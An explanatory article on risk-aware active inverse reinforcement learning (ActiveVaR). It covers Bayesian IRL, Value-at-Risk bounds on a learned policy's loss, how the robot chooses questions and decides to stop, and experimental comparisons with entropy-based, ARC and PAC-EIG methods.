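# Risk-aware active inverse reinforcement learning (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018)

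## What problem does the method address, and what did earlier methods do?

In risk-aware active inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations and chooses what to ask its teacher next. Suppose a person shows the robot how to place a vase by setting it down once at the centre of a table. The person may have wanted the vase at the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happened to stand there. The demonstration fits all of these intentions, but they can call for different placements once somebody moves the cup. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) uses this example to introduce the question of how a robot can ask for help in situations where its learned behaviour could be badly wrong. Brown, Cui and Niekum, who worked at the University of Texas at Austin, presented the paper at the second Conference on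 Robot Learning and called their algorithm ActiveVaR. They wanted people who do not write code to be able to teach robots, because robots are moving from factories into homes, hotels and hospitals, where engineers cannot foresee every task.

### Rewards and the behaviour they explain

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations the robot can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Much of the research on this problem tests methods in gridworlds, where the states are cells, the actions are steps up, down, left and right, and the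 reward might be high in a goal cell and negative in a puddle.

A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return of one run is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The expected return, V(π; R), is the return averaged over all sources of randomness. The optimal policy for R has the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a; R) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

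Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner knows the Markov decision process (MDP) except for its reward, and infers the reward that a demonstrator is pursuing by watching them act. Inferring the reward is useful because a robot can then compute a new policy when its surroundings change, instead of copying a policy that covers only the situations it was shown.

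Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Cui and Niekum point out in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018) that a reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal. Doubling every reward also does not change the optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The demonstrator keeps returning to one state, and the action it takes there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain this behaviour.

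Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy. More data of the same kind does not solve it, since the reward stays unidentifiable even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes IRL as fundamentally ill-posed, but cites results showing that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of transition rules resolve the ambiguity, at least when the demonstrator's choices follow a particular model of randomness (entropy regularization). A robot that watches its teacher in one fixed environment is left with many candidate rewards.

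### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir's answer was to keep all the candidates and weigh them. Bayesian IRL starts from a prior P(R), a probability distribution over reward functions before any demonstration, and combines it with the demonstrations D by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The result is the posterior, the distribution over reward functions once the demonstrations have come in. The formula needs a model of how a demonstrator with reward R behaves, and the standard one is a softmax:

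P(a | s, R) = exp(c · Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(c · Q(s, b; R)), with the sum running over all actions b

The demonstrator is more likely to take an action the better it is under R, but can still make mistakes. The parameter c represents confidence in the demonstrator. If a state has two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, and c = 2, the demonstrator takes the better action with probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88, and the worse one with probability 0.12. The demonstrator chooses at random when c = 0, and the probability of the better action rises to 0.993 when c = 5.

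Inverting this model gives a posterior over rewards. If one candidate reward gives two actions Q-values of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and the prior treats the candidates equally, then with c = 2 one demonstration of the first action moves the posterior to 0.88 for the first candidate and 0.12 for the second. A second identical demonstration moves it to 0.98 and 0.02, because the likelihoods of separate state-action pairs multiply. If the second demonstration shows the opposite action instead, the posterior returns to even odds. The softmax is attractive because a single mistake by the teacher does not eliminate the true reward, but the effect of a mistake depends on c, which somebody has to choose. Cui and Niekum used c = 200 with a simulated teacher that made no errors, and found that lower values helped when the teacher's labels were noisy. Because c multiplies the Q-values, its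 meaning also depends on the scale of the rewards.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between fixed bounds when nothing is known, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible reward. Brown and colleagues use the uniform prior.

The posterior has no closed form except in special cases, so the robot draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's version, keeps one reward function at a time. At each step it proposes a small random change, computes the ratio of the changed reward's posterior probability to the current one's, and accepts the change with probability equal to that ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. The intractable normalizing constant of Bayes' theorem cancels in the ratio. After many steps, the rewards visited are approximately a sample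 from the posterior. The robot can then pick the most probable reward in the sample. The optimal policy for that reward is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) policy, the robot's current best guess at the task.

Computing the Q-values is the slow step, because each proposed reward may require solving the MDP again. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) needed around 12,000 samples for a gridworld of 100 states. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the softmax model but replaces MCMC, which scales poorly to large problems, with a neural network that approximates the distribution over Q-values. It presents the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

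### What a wrong guess costs

Uncertainty about the reward need not do any harm. What the owner of the robot cares about is the policy loss, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the return of the policy the robot actually follows, both measured under the same reward:

loss(π, R) = V(optimal policy for R; R) − V(π; R)

Brown and colleagues call it the expected value difference, also commonly known as regret. It is never negative and is zero when π is optimal for R.

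Suppose the robot has settled on "put the vase at the centre". If the teacher meant "anywhere on the table", the robot loses nothing and doesn't need to learn the difference. If the teacher meant "above the cup", the robot loses nothing when the cup is at the centre, but loses some reward when the cup is elsewhere. The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it can't know its actual loss, but it can calculate the loss under each reward sampled from the posterior to get a distribution of possible losses.

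Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy optimal for the posterior's mean reward has the smallest expected loss, because a fixed policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. They also warned that the single most probable reward can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks. Brown and colleagues nevertheless evaluate the MAP policy, which is optimal for that most probable reward, though they note that their method accepts any other policy. The "risk" in their title is the possible loss of the robot's policy. Risk-sensitive IRL, which *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses, instead models the human demonstrator's own attitude to risk.

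### Three earlier ways to choose a question

People who choose their own demonstrations for a robot tend to choose uninformative ones, because robots differ from people in body, senses and internal representation, and people struggle to judge what would help the robot learn. In active learning, the robot chooses what to ask the teacher. The simplest kind of question is an action query, in which the robot specifies a state and the teacher gives the right action for it.

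Lopes and colleagues, who introduced the idea to IRL, show the benefit on a line of 21 points from −1 to 1, where the reward peaks at 0.15 and the learner knows the right move only near the two ends. Their algorithm queried the teacher at 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly as a bisection search would. Questions can settle what the teacher would do in states that the demonstrations missed, but Lopes and colleagues stress that questions cannot remove the ambiguity that remains even when the teacher's policy is known perfectly.

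Their algorithm queries the state where the entropy of the policy, averaged over actions, is highest. Each sampled reward implies a probability for each action at a state. For each action, the algorithm sorts these probabilities into intervals and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram (a measure of how spread out it is). In a 15×15 gridworld where only the position of the goal was unknown, the algorithm matched the accuracy of random questions with about a third of the data. In a 10×10 gridworld where every cell had its own independent reward, it had no apparent advantage, because an answer about one cell carried no information about the rest, which limits any method of choosing questions.

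Brown and colleagues object that the entropy used in Lopes's method ignores both the policy the robot will execute and how much is at stake in a state. For example, at a fork in a corridor, half the plausible rewards might favour left and half right, all by a small margin. At a stairwell, nine in ten might favour the robot's current action, while one in ten make it disastrous. The entropy is 1 bit at the fork and about 0.47 bits at the stairwell, so the robot asks about the fork, even though a mistake at the stairwell could be much worse. Brown and colleagues add that the method has no meaningful rule for when to stop asking.

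*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) takes the objection too far. It describes a state where one action gives a reward of either 5 or 7 and the other gives 1. The best action is certain, yet the paper computes an entropy of 1.0 there, compared with 0.86 in a state where the best action is in doubt. With the paper's softmax setting of 2, the two candidate probabilities for the better action are roughly 0.9997 and 0.99999. Unless the bins were extremely narrow, Lopes's method would put both probabilities in the same bin, giving an entropy of zero. The example works against a version of the criterion that counts every distinct probability as a separate outcome, while the corridor and stairwell examples are a problem for both versions.

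Cohn, Durfee and Singh had already called entropy a mere proxy in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), because a wrong action is catastrophic in some states and harmless in others, and some states hardly ever occur. They proposed choosing the question with the highest expected gain in value. For each possible answer to a candidate question, the algorithm updates the posterior, computes the best policy under the updated beliefs, and calculates how much more value that policy has than the old one under those beliefs. It then averages these gains, weighted by the probability of each answer. This rule is optimal in expectation for a single question, but not necessarily for a series of questions.

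Computing expected gain is slow because the algorithm has to plan again for each hypothetical answer. In Cohn and colleagues' implementation, evaluating a question by entropy was about 200 times faster. In a driving simulation, entropy found the better question when time was short, but expected gain did better once about three seconds were available. Brown and colleagues also complain mainly about computation time, and consider the method impractical for a robot that must respond in real time. They also say that existing approaches do not explicitly use the performance of the learned policy to generate queries. That is too sweeping a description of Cohn's method, whose formula includes the value of the current policy. But the formula averages over the plausible rewards, so a small chance of a very large loss can disappear in the mean.

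Earlier in 2018, Cui and Niekum had introduced a different algorithm, ARC (Active Reward learning from Critiques). They thought it unnatural for people to name the best action in an isolated state. ARC instead uses critique queries, in which the robot shows a trajectory and the teacher divides it into good and bad segments. It gives a "good" label on an action the softmax probability given above, and a "bad" label one minus that probability.

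ARC chooses the trajectory with the highest expected information gain about the reward. For a single state-action pair, it supposes that the teacher says "good", samples a new posterior, and measures its distance from the old one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It does the same for "bad", then weights the two distances by how likely each label is. Without the weights, a label with a 1% chance of occurring could dominate because it would change the posterior so much. Scoring every trajectory this way is infeasible, since four actions and eight steps already allow 65,536 of them from one starting state. ARC therefore draws its candidates from the optimal policies of sampled rewards and adds up the gains along each, giving later steps less weight. It still needs two MCMC runs for every state-action pair it considers.

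Brown and colleagues criticize ARC because its sampling takes a lot of computation and because it seeks information without considering how well the current policy performs. Cui and Niekum's own example, a 5×5 gridworld with four successive questions, supports the second criticism. The second question cut the entropy of the reward distribution from about 232 to 160, but cut the policy loss only from 32% to 28%. The fourth question barely changed the entropy, from 151.7 to 150.4, but cut the loss from 24% to zero. One run on a toy problem is weak evidence, but it shows that learning a lot about the reward doesn't always improve the policy much.

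Earlier methods did not consider where the learned policy might fail worst because, according to Brown and colleagues, there was no practical way to estimate how badly a policy might do when the true reward is unknown. Existing theoretical guarantees were too loose to use. Shortly before the 2018 paper, Brown and Niekum made such estimates practical by publishing a much tighter bound based on Value-at-Risk.

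## How does the method measure risk, choose a question and decide to stop?

Value-at-Risk comes from finance, where it is the loss that an investment will exceed only with a small, stated probability. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to policy loss. The α-Value-at-Risk (α-VaR) of a policy is the α-quantile of its loss over the posterior. With α = 0.95, the loss exceeds the α-VaR with probability at most 5%. Their example is a hospital robot that people have taught by demonstration to lift patients from their beds. Before the robot touches a patient, somebody should know how much worse than the ideal its policy could plausibly be.

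### From sampled rewards to a bound

The calculation needs a common scale for rewards. Brown and Niekum assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features. In a gridworld, a feature might record whether a cell is mud, and its weight would represent how good or bad it is to stand in mud. Rescaling the weights does not change the optimal policy, but it rescales every loss, so without a fixed scale the loss could take any positive value. They therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 (an L1 norm of 1). This excludes only the reward that is zero everywhere, since any other can be rescaled to fit.

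The robot draws N reward functions from the posterior, computes the loss of its policy under each, and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The obvious estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the loss 95% of the way up the list. But a finite sample may by chance contain too few of the bad rewards, and then the estimate is too low. To guard against this, the robot goes slightly further up. Each draw falls below the true quantile with probability α, so the number of draws below it follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1−α)). A normal approximation to that distribution gives the position k at which the loss is above the true α-VaR with confidence 1−δ:

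k = ⌈Nα + z(1−δ) · √(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉

The term z(1−δ) is the standard normal quantile, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 1000 and α = 0.95, the mean is 950 and the standard deviation is 6.89, so k = ⌈950 + 11.34 − 0.5⌉ = 961. The robot therefore uses the 961st smallest loss as its bound instead of the 950th. With 100 draws it would use the 99th smallest, and with 10,000 the 9,536th, which is proportionally much closer to the 95% mark.

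*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) re-derives the rule with the exact binomial distribution and also picks the 961st loss. Strictly, both versions should pick the 962nd, because the 961st is above the true quantile with probability 94% and the 962nd with probability just under 96%, but the error is harmless at this sample size.

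### How the bound did in its first tests

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 gridworlds with eight kinds of terrain, where 30% of moves went to one side of the intended direction. After one demonstration, the 0.95-VaR bound averaged 0.94. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, based on Hoeffding's inequality, was 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94.

The comparison makes the new bound look slightly better than it is, because Syed and Schapire's bound is too loose here to be informative. The weights have an L1 norm of 1 and each cell has one kind of terrain, so the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1. With γ = 0.9, no policy in these gridworlds can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Syed and Schapire's bound was still 47.53 after nine demonstrations, so almost any usable bound would have been far tighter. The new bound of 0.94 is still useful,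 since it is well below the limit of 10. However, much of its tightness comes from a prior and a model of the demonstrator, whereas Syed and Schapire's bound holds whatever the true reward is.

The 0.95-VaR bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials, and the 0.99-VaR bound was in all of them. The conditions were favorable because the demonstrations were perfect and the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the robot used as its prior. Brown and Niekum then made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time. The bound remained accurate when the confidence parameter c, which reflects how much the robot trusts the demonstrator, was between 1 and 10. With c = 50, it was often too low because Bayesian IRL treated the random actions as deliberate.

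In a driving simulation, the 0.95-VaR bound ranked three policies correctly by safety because it concentrates on plausible rewards, while a worst-case baseline ranked them wrongly. The baseline assumed the worst possible reward, which puts all the weight on the feature that differs most between the policy and the demonstration. Given one demonstration of safe driving, it ranked a policy that ignored other cars as the safest and one that tried to hit cars second. It ranked a careful policy that preferred the right-hand lane last, because that policy's use of the lanes differed most from the demonstration. The 0.95-VaR bound was 0.85 for the careful policy, 1.09 for the one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit them.

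Brown and Niekum also used the bound to change a policy. In a small gridworld, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The algorithm changed the robot's action in one state at a time, each time making the change that most reduced the 0.99-VaR, until no change reduced it further. The resulting policy avoided red cells because they might be very bad. This hedging needs no teacher, but it wastes effort if the red cells are nearly harmless, which the robot could have found out by asking.

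### What the two probabilities cover

The bound involves two probabilities, α and δ, that are easy to confuse. α concerns uncertainty about the reward. The demonstrations leave several rewards plausible, and the bound ignores the worst 5% of them, weighted by probability. More demonstrations usually reduce this uncertainty. δ concerns sampling error. The robot estimates the quantile from a sample of the posterior, so the estimate may be off. This error shrinks with more computing time, not with more demonstrations.

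Value-at-Risk doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of cases are, so a 3% chance of wrecking the kitchen and a 3% chance of spilling some water can leave the 0.95-VaR equally low. Brown and Niekum chose the measure because it is well known and easy to compute from samples. They note that other measures would fit the same framework, including Conditional Value-at-Risk, which averages the losses in the tail.

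Neither probability accounts for mistakes in the model. If c is too high, the prior rules out the teacher's real reward, or the features leave out something the teacher cares about, the posterior will be wrong and so will its quantile. For example, a robot with no feature for "fragile" can't assign any loss to breaking things. Trinh and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot shares the demonstrator's features, which they call a strong assumption but a common one in research on human-robot interaction.

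The formula for k also assumes independent draws, but MCMC draws are correlated because each sampled reward is a small step from the one before. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth reward after that, which leaves about 495. This thinning reduces the correlation but may not remove it. If 1,000 draws carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the robot should go about 99% of the way up the list, but using the formula, it would go only 96% of the way. They also deleted duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. A teacher who repeated an action in the same state therefore added no evidence in their experiments.

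### How ActiveVaR picks a question

Brown and Niekum had already suggested that a robot whose bound is too high could request more demonstrations, but not which ones. For that the robot needs to know where its risk lies. In ActiveVaR, Brown and colleagues compute the loss separately for each state s in which the robot might start:

loss(s, R) = V(s; optimal policy for R) − V(s; MAP policy)

Both values are expected returns under the same sampled reward R. The version with action queries then runs as follows:

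1. Draw a sample of reward functions by Bayesian IRL from the demonstrations so far.
2. Take the most probable reward and compute its optimal policy, the MAP policy.
3. For each starting state, compute the loss of the MAP policy under every sampled reward, sort the losses and read off the α-VaR.
4. Ask the teacher for the right action in the state with the highest α-VaR, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
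5. Sample the rewards again, update the MAP policy and recompute the α-VaR of every starting state. Stop if the highest is below the threshold ε, and otherwise return to step 4.

The robot checks the threshold only after an answer, so it always asks at least one question, even if the initial demonstrations were sufficient.

The corridor fork and the stairwell show how ActiveVaR differs from asking by entropy. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of a wrong turn at the fork, with a loss of 1, and a 10% chance of disaster at the stairwell, with a loss of 50. The 0.95-VaR is then 1 at the fork and 50 at the stairwell, so ActiveVaR asks about the stairwell. If the chance of disaster were only 3%, the stairwell's 0.95-VaR would be zero and the robot would ask about the fork. The choice of α therefore determines which dangers the robot can detect. A higher α requires more samples: for 95% confidence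 that the largest sampled loss is at least as large as the true VaR, the robot needs at least 59 independent draws for α = 0.95, or 299 for α = 0.99.

The procedure takes little computation for an active IRL method. Bayesian IRL already computes the optimal values for each sampled reward, so the robot only has to compute the value of its own policy under the same rewards. The robot reruns the inference once per answer, whereas ARC and the method of Cohn and colleagues both have to work through hypothetical answers before choosing a question.

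ActiveVaR makes this saving by asking about the riskiest state instead of estimating how much the answer to each candidate question is likely to reduce the risk. That estimate would be a more direct way to pursue the stated aim, which is to reduce the worst-case loss with as few questions as possible. Brown and colleagues call their method "a good approximation" for this objective, but they offer no proof and no bound on how much worse the resulting questions can be. The approximation is reasonable when the robot's doubtful decision comes right at the start. However, the loss from a state also includes mistakes the robot would make later, and Bajgar and colleagues give a counterexample in which a question about a later state is more useful.

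In the variant with critique queries, the robot again finds the state with the highest α-VaR. It then follows its MAP policy from there for a fixed number of steps, and the teacher marks the good and bad segments. This suits the risk measure because a state's α-VaR depends on how the robot's current policy performs from that state, so the teacher sees the behaviour that might go wrong. But a "bad" label only marks an action as wrong without identifying the right one, which the answer to an action query does.

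### Searching through the states

When the Alignment Newsletter summarized the ActiveVaR paper in *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how the algorithm could search over exponentially many states, and whether it sampled them. He said he had only skimmed the paper. The number of states does grow exponentially with the number of things that can vary. For example, ten objects that can each be in ten places have ten billion possible arrangements.

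Brown and colleagues score every starting state for risk when the task is small, as in an 8×8 gridworld with 64 cells, and a random sample of states when the task is continuous. They don't use a more sophisticated search. For the table-setting robot, a state is a layout of the table, and the robot generated 50 random layouts and asked about the riskiest. Shah's guess was therefore correct for the larger tasks.

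Sampling 50 random layouts is enough to find a useful question, because the riskiest of them will usually be worth asking about. It is less reliable for deciding when to stop. If one layout in a hundred is dangerous, the sample will include no dangerous layouts about 60% of the time, and its highest α-VaR may then be misleadingly low.

Like the list of states, the repeated planning inside MCMC is an obstacle to larger tasks. In his dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020), Brown describes the method behind the bound as sample-efficient but computationally inefficient for complex, high-dimensional tasks.

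### When the robot stops asking

The robot stops when the α-VaR is below ε for every starting state. Because ε is an amount of loss that somebody has decided to accept, this rule has a clear meaning, which a limit on entropy lacks. Brown and colleagues knew of no earlier work with such a stopping condition.

Risk-aware active inverse reinforcement learning describes the stopping threshold as a limit on the α-VaR of the learned policy, but the algorithm checks states one at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in any of ten rooms, and in each room a different 3% of the posterior would make its policy lose 100. Every room has a 0.95-VaR of zero, so the robot stops asking questions. Yet there is a 30% chance that its policy loses 100 in one of the rooms, which is an average loss of 10 over all ten. The 2017 bound, which averages over starting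 states before taking the quantile, would have detected this risk. Checking the worst state is the stricter test when the same few reward functions cause high losses in every state.

Someone also has to choose ε, and a raw loss of 0.3 means little to a robot's owner. For the table-setting task, Brown and colleagues therefore measured loss as the distance between where the robot would put the object and the best position under each sampled reward. A teacher can easily say that five centimetres is close enough. But this measure also counts harmless differences as loss, such as the exact position of a vase when the teacher would accept it anywhere.

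For other tasks, Appendix B of the paper proposes a percentage:

normalized loss = (V(s; optimal policy) − V(s; MAP policy)) / V(s; optimal policy)

If the optimal return is 20 and the robot's return is 19, the normalized loss is 5%. An owner could set ε to 5%, or to 1% for a more delicate job.

The formula works only when the optimal return is well above zero. With an optimal return of 0.1 and a robot that gets 0, a trivial loss of 0.1 becomes 100%. With an optimal return of exactly zero, the percentage is undefined. The problem is worse when returns are negative, which is common in tasks that penalize every step. If the best possible return is −10 and the robot gets −12, the normalized loss is −20%, which is below any positive threshold. A robot that gets −30 scores −200% and so appears even safer. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the percentage without changing which policy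 is best. For example, in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every return by 10.

Trinh and colleagues, including Brown, later replaced the denominator with the optimal return minus the return of a policy that acts at random. The normalized loss is then 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a policy that does no better than chance. In the example with negative returns, if random behaviour gets −30, the robot that gets −12 has a normalized loss of 2/20, or 10%. Adding a constant to all the rewards no longer changes the result, because the constant cancels. The denominator is still close to zero when all policies do about equally well, so small losses can look large, but this error makes the robot ask too many questions rather than too few.

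Appendix B suggests using the percentage throughout the algorithm, which would also change which questions it asks. It would ask about a state with an optimal return of 0.1 and a possible loss of 0.1 (100%) before one with an optimal return of 100 and a possible loss of 50 (50%). Trinh and colleagues use their percentage only to decide when to stop, and choose the next question by the raw loss.

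## Does asking by risk work better than asking by uncertainty?

ActiveVaR outperformed policy entropy in gridworlds, both in the original experiments and in a re-test by a group at Oxford in 2025. It has at best matched the per-question performance of methods that choose questions by expected information gain. Only the gridworld experiments in the original paper compared ActiveVaR with another active method, although Brown and colleagues claim in their abstract that it beats standard active IRL methods in gridworlds, simulated driving and table setting.

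### Asking for single actions

A small gridworld with white, yellow, green and blue cells shows how the two criteria differ. The robot starts from white cells and doesn't know what any colour is worth. It has seen one demonstration, from a white cell into a green one. Entropy and ActiveVaR both first ask about the bottom-right white cell. Entropy then picks another cell next to a blue one, while ActiveVaR picks a cell next to a yellow one.

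The robot cannot avoid blue from any of the rightmost cells, so more questions there are wasted. Policy loss reflects this because it is the optimal return minus the robot's return. If crossing blue carries a penalty of 5 and every route crosses it once at the same point, the penalty lowers both returns equally and cancels out. The entropy there can still stay high.

For the main comparison, Brown and colleagues used 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features. Each feature had a random continuous value in every cell, and the true weights were also random. They measured the average loss of the robot's policy after each answer, and ActiveVaR reduced this loss faster than the entropy-based method.

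Entropy was a strong baseline. When Cui and Niekum tested it on grids with the same numbers of cells and features, it had a lower loss than ARC in the early rounds, and ARC had a much lower loss than random choice. But entropy had an advantage in that test because it received the right action for eight states per round, while ARC received only good and bad labels for eight steps.

### Asking for critiques

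The experiment with critique queries compared ActiveVaR with ARC, which chooses the trajectory with the highest expected information gain. Each query showed the teacher an eight-step trajectory. ARC reduced the loss more per query than ActiveVaR, which did only slightly better than showing the robot's policy from a random state. But ARC took 865.7 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.0101 seconds for ActiveVaR and 0.0015 seconds for choosing the state at random.

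Brown and colleagues conclude that ActiveVaR performs comparably to ARC with three orders of magnitude less computation. "Comparably" is generous, because ActiveVaR did worse per question in their own results. They also understate the difference in computation, since their timings differ by a factor of about 86,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

The factor would be smaller if it covered everything the teacher has to wait for. A hundredth of a second is too short for the thousands of MCMC steps that Bayesian IRL usually takes, so the timing probably covers only the choice of question. Both methods must also rerun the inference after each answer. If that took 5 seconds, the totals would be about 871 seconds for ARC and 5 for ActiveVaR, a factor of about 170. ActiveVaR would still be the only one a person could work with in real time. With ARC, a robot could score different trajectories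 on separate processors. Brown and colleagues say that ARC's inference cannot run in parallel, but this is true only along a single trajectory, where the score of each step depends on the labels assumed for earlier steps.

Comparing methods by the number of questions also ignores how much work each question takes. Cui and Niekum counted each demonstrated action, label or mark between two segments as one unit of effort. Their eight-step critiques needed about two marks on average, and by this measure ARC did better than entropy. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off when the teacher demonstrates whole trajectories. The robot learned more from one trajectory than from one action, but it learned even more from the same number of actions in separately chosen states. Which kind of question is better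 therefore depends on how much work it takes the teacher to answer.

Brown and colleagues think ActiveVaR had only a small lead over random choice because every cell in their gridworlds had a value for all 48 features, which made almost any question informative. In Appendix A, they tried a grid with sparse features and rewards, where trajectories from only a few starting states would teach the robot much. ActiveVaR's lead was much larger over ten runs in this one selected environment.

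The appendix also compares ActiveVaR with random choice on worst-case loss, which ActiveVaR tries to reduce. In a similar grid where the robot could start anywhere, random choice needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. This is the clearest evidence that ActiveVaR achieves its aim, but Brown and colleagues did not run entropy or ARC in this test.

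### Driving and table setting

The driving experiment shows which states ActiveVaR queries, but not whether those queries help. The robot drives on a three-lane road at twice the speed of two other cars, and can move left, move right or stay in its lane. Brown and colleagues gave the demonstrations themselves with a keyboard, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. As they gave more demonstrations, the states with the highest 0.95-VaR shifted towards rare situations that the demonstrations had not covered. Those are sensible states to ask about, but the experiment had no true reward function from which to calculate a loss, and no rival method for comparison.

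The table-setting experiment did measure performance. In one task the robot learned to put a vase at the centre of a table without placing it on any of four other objects. In the other it learned to put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. The reward for a position was a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each object and nine at fixed points spread evenly over the table. These bumps let the robot represent both "near the bowl" and "at the centre of the table", so it has to work out which the teacher means.

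For each question, the robot generated 50 candidate layouts by moving one object at a time. Brown and colleagues averaged the results over 100 trials and measured the placement error on 200 random test layouts. ActiveVaR had smaller errors than the only baseline, a robot that asked about random layouts. A simulated teacher gave demonstrations generated from a synthetic reward function. The researchers used a real robot only at the end, to try out the learned rewards in a variety of layouts.

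Brown, Cui and Niekum also compared the 0.95-VaR bound with the worst placement error the robot made. Averaged over the trials, the bound was higher than the error and came closer to it as demonstrations accumulated. These averages don't show in how many trials the bound was too low, which a robot's owner would need to know.

### The 2025 re-test

In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with their own method, PAC-EIG, which gathers information only about the robot's possible mistakes. The name combines "probably approximately correct" (PAC) and "expected information gain" (EIG). A policy is probably approximately correct if its loss, averaged over starting states, is at most ε with probability at least α. Apart from the averaging, this is close to ActiveVaR's stopping rule.

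PAC-EIG relies on immediate regret, which is what the robot loses by taking its own action in a state and then acting optimally:

immediate regret(s) = V(s; optimal policy) − Q(s, robot's action)

For each state and each alternative action, PAC-EIG sorts the robot's action into one of three classes: at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse, or worse by (1 − γ)ε or more. It then selects the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about these classes. If the robot's action in a state is certain to be the best, there is nothing left to learn about its class. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because losses add up over time. A robot that loses at most (1 − γ)ε at every step loses at most (1 − γ)ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε in total. A weighted version multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted.

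The re-test used two kinds of gridworld in which every cell had its own random reward. The robot began with no demonstrations and asked for one action at a time. The simulated teacher made mistakes according to the softmax model. Bajgar and colleagues ran 16 random instances of each kind for 150 questions:

- **8×8 grids, with the robot equally likely to start in any cell.** ActiveVaR roughly matched PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG, which seeks information about the reward itself. All three had lower losses than Lopes's entropy method.
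- **10×10 grids, with only two starting cells.** Weighted PAC-EIG reached zero loss by the 50th question. ActiveVaR, Reward-EIG and plain PAC-EIG performed about equally well and fell behind it.

Since plain PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR on the larger grids, the advantage came from the weighting. With two starting cells, the robot never visits much of the grid. ActiveVaR's pseudocode takes the maximum over all states, so the robot can ask about cells where a mistake would be serious but that it will never reach. Scoring only the starting states would not solve this for action queries, because the robot could then ask about only two cells.

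ActiveVaR also had no advantage in speed. Every method took less than 0.03 seconds to choose a question, while the inference took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes. Unlike ARC, the new methods estimate information gain from samples the robot already has, without rerunning the inference for each hypothetical answer.

PAC-EIG is proven to need a finite expected number of questions to reach the PAC standard, even when the teacher makes mistakes. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is some state where the robot's action could be either right or significantly wrong. The teacher would behave differently in the two cases, so asking there yields at least a certain amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that much information forever.

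The bound is far too loose for planning. It comes to about 15 trillion questions for an 8×8 grid with five actions, a softmax parameter of 2, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9. It does show that the method cannot keep asking useless questions forever. Bajgar and colleagues prove the bound for plain PAC-EIG, which only matched ActiveVaR, and say that most of their points extend to the weighted version.

ActiveVaR has no such guarantee, and it can get stuck on one question. Take the ten rooms for which the stopping rule failed, and add a hallway where every action leads to a random room. Each room still has a 0.95-VaR of zero, but there is a 30% chance that the robot would lose 100 in one of them. If it would, the expected loss from the hallway is 0.9 × 100/10 = 9. The hallway's 0.95-VaR is therefore 9, and ActiveVaR asks about it. Because all actions there are equivalent, the robot learns nothing from the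 answer and asks the same question again.

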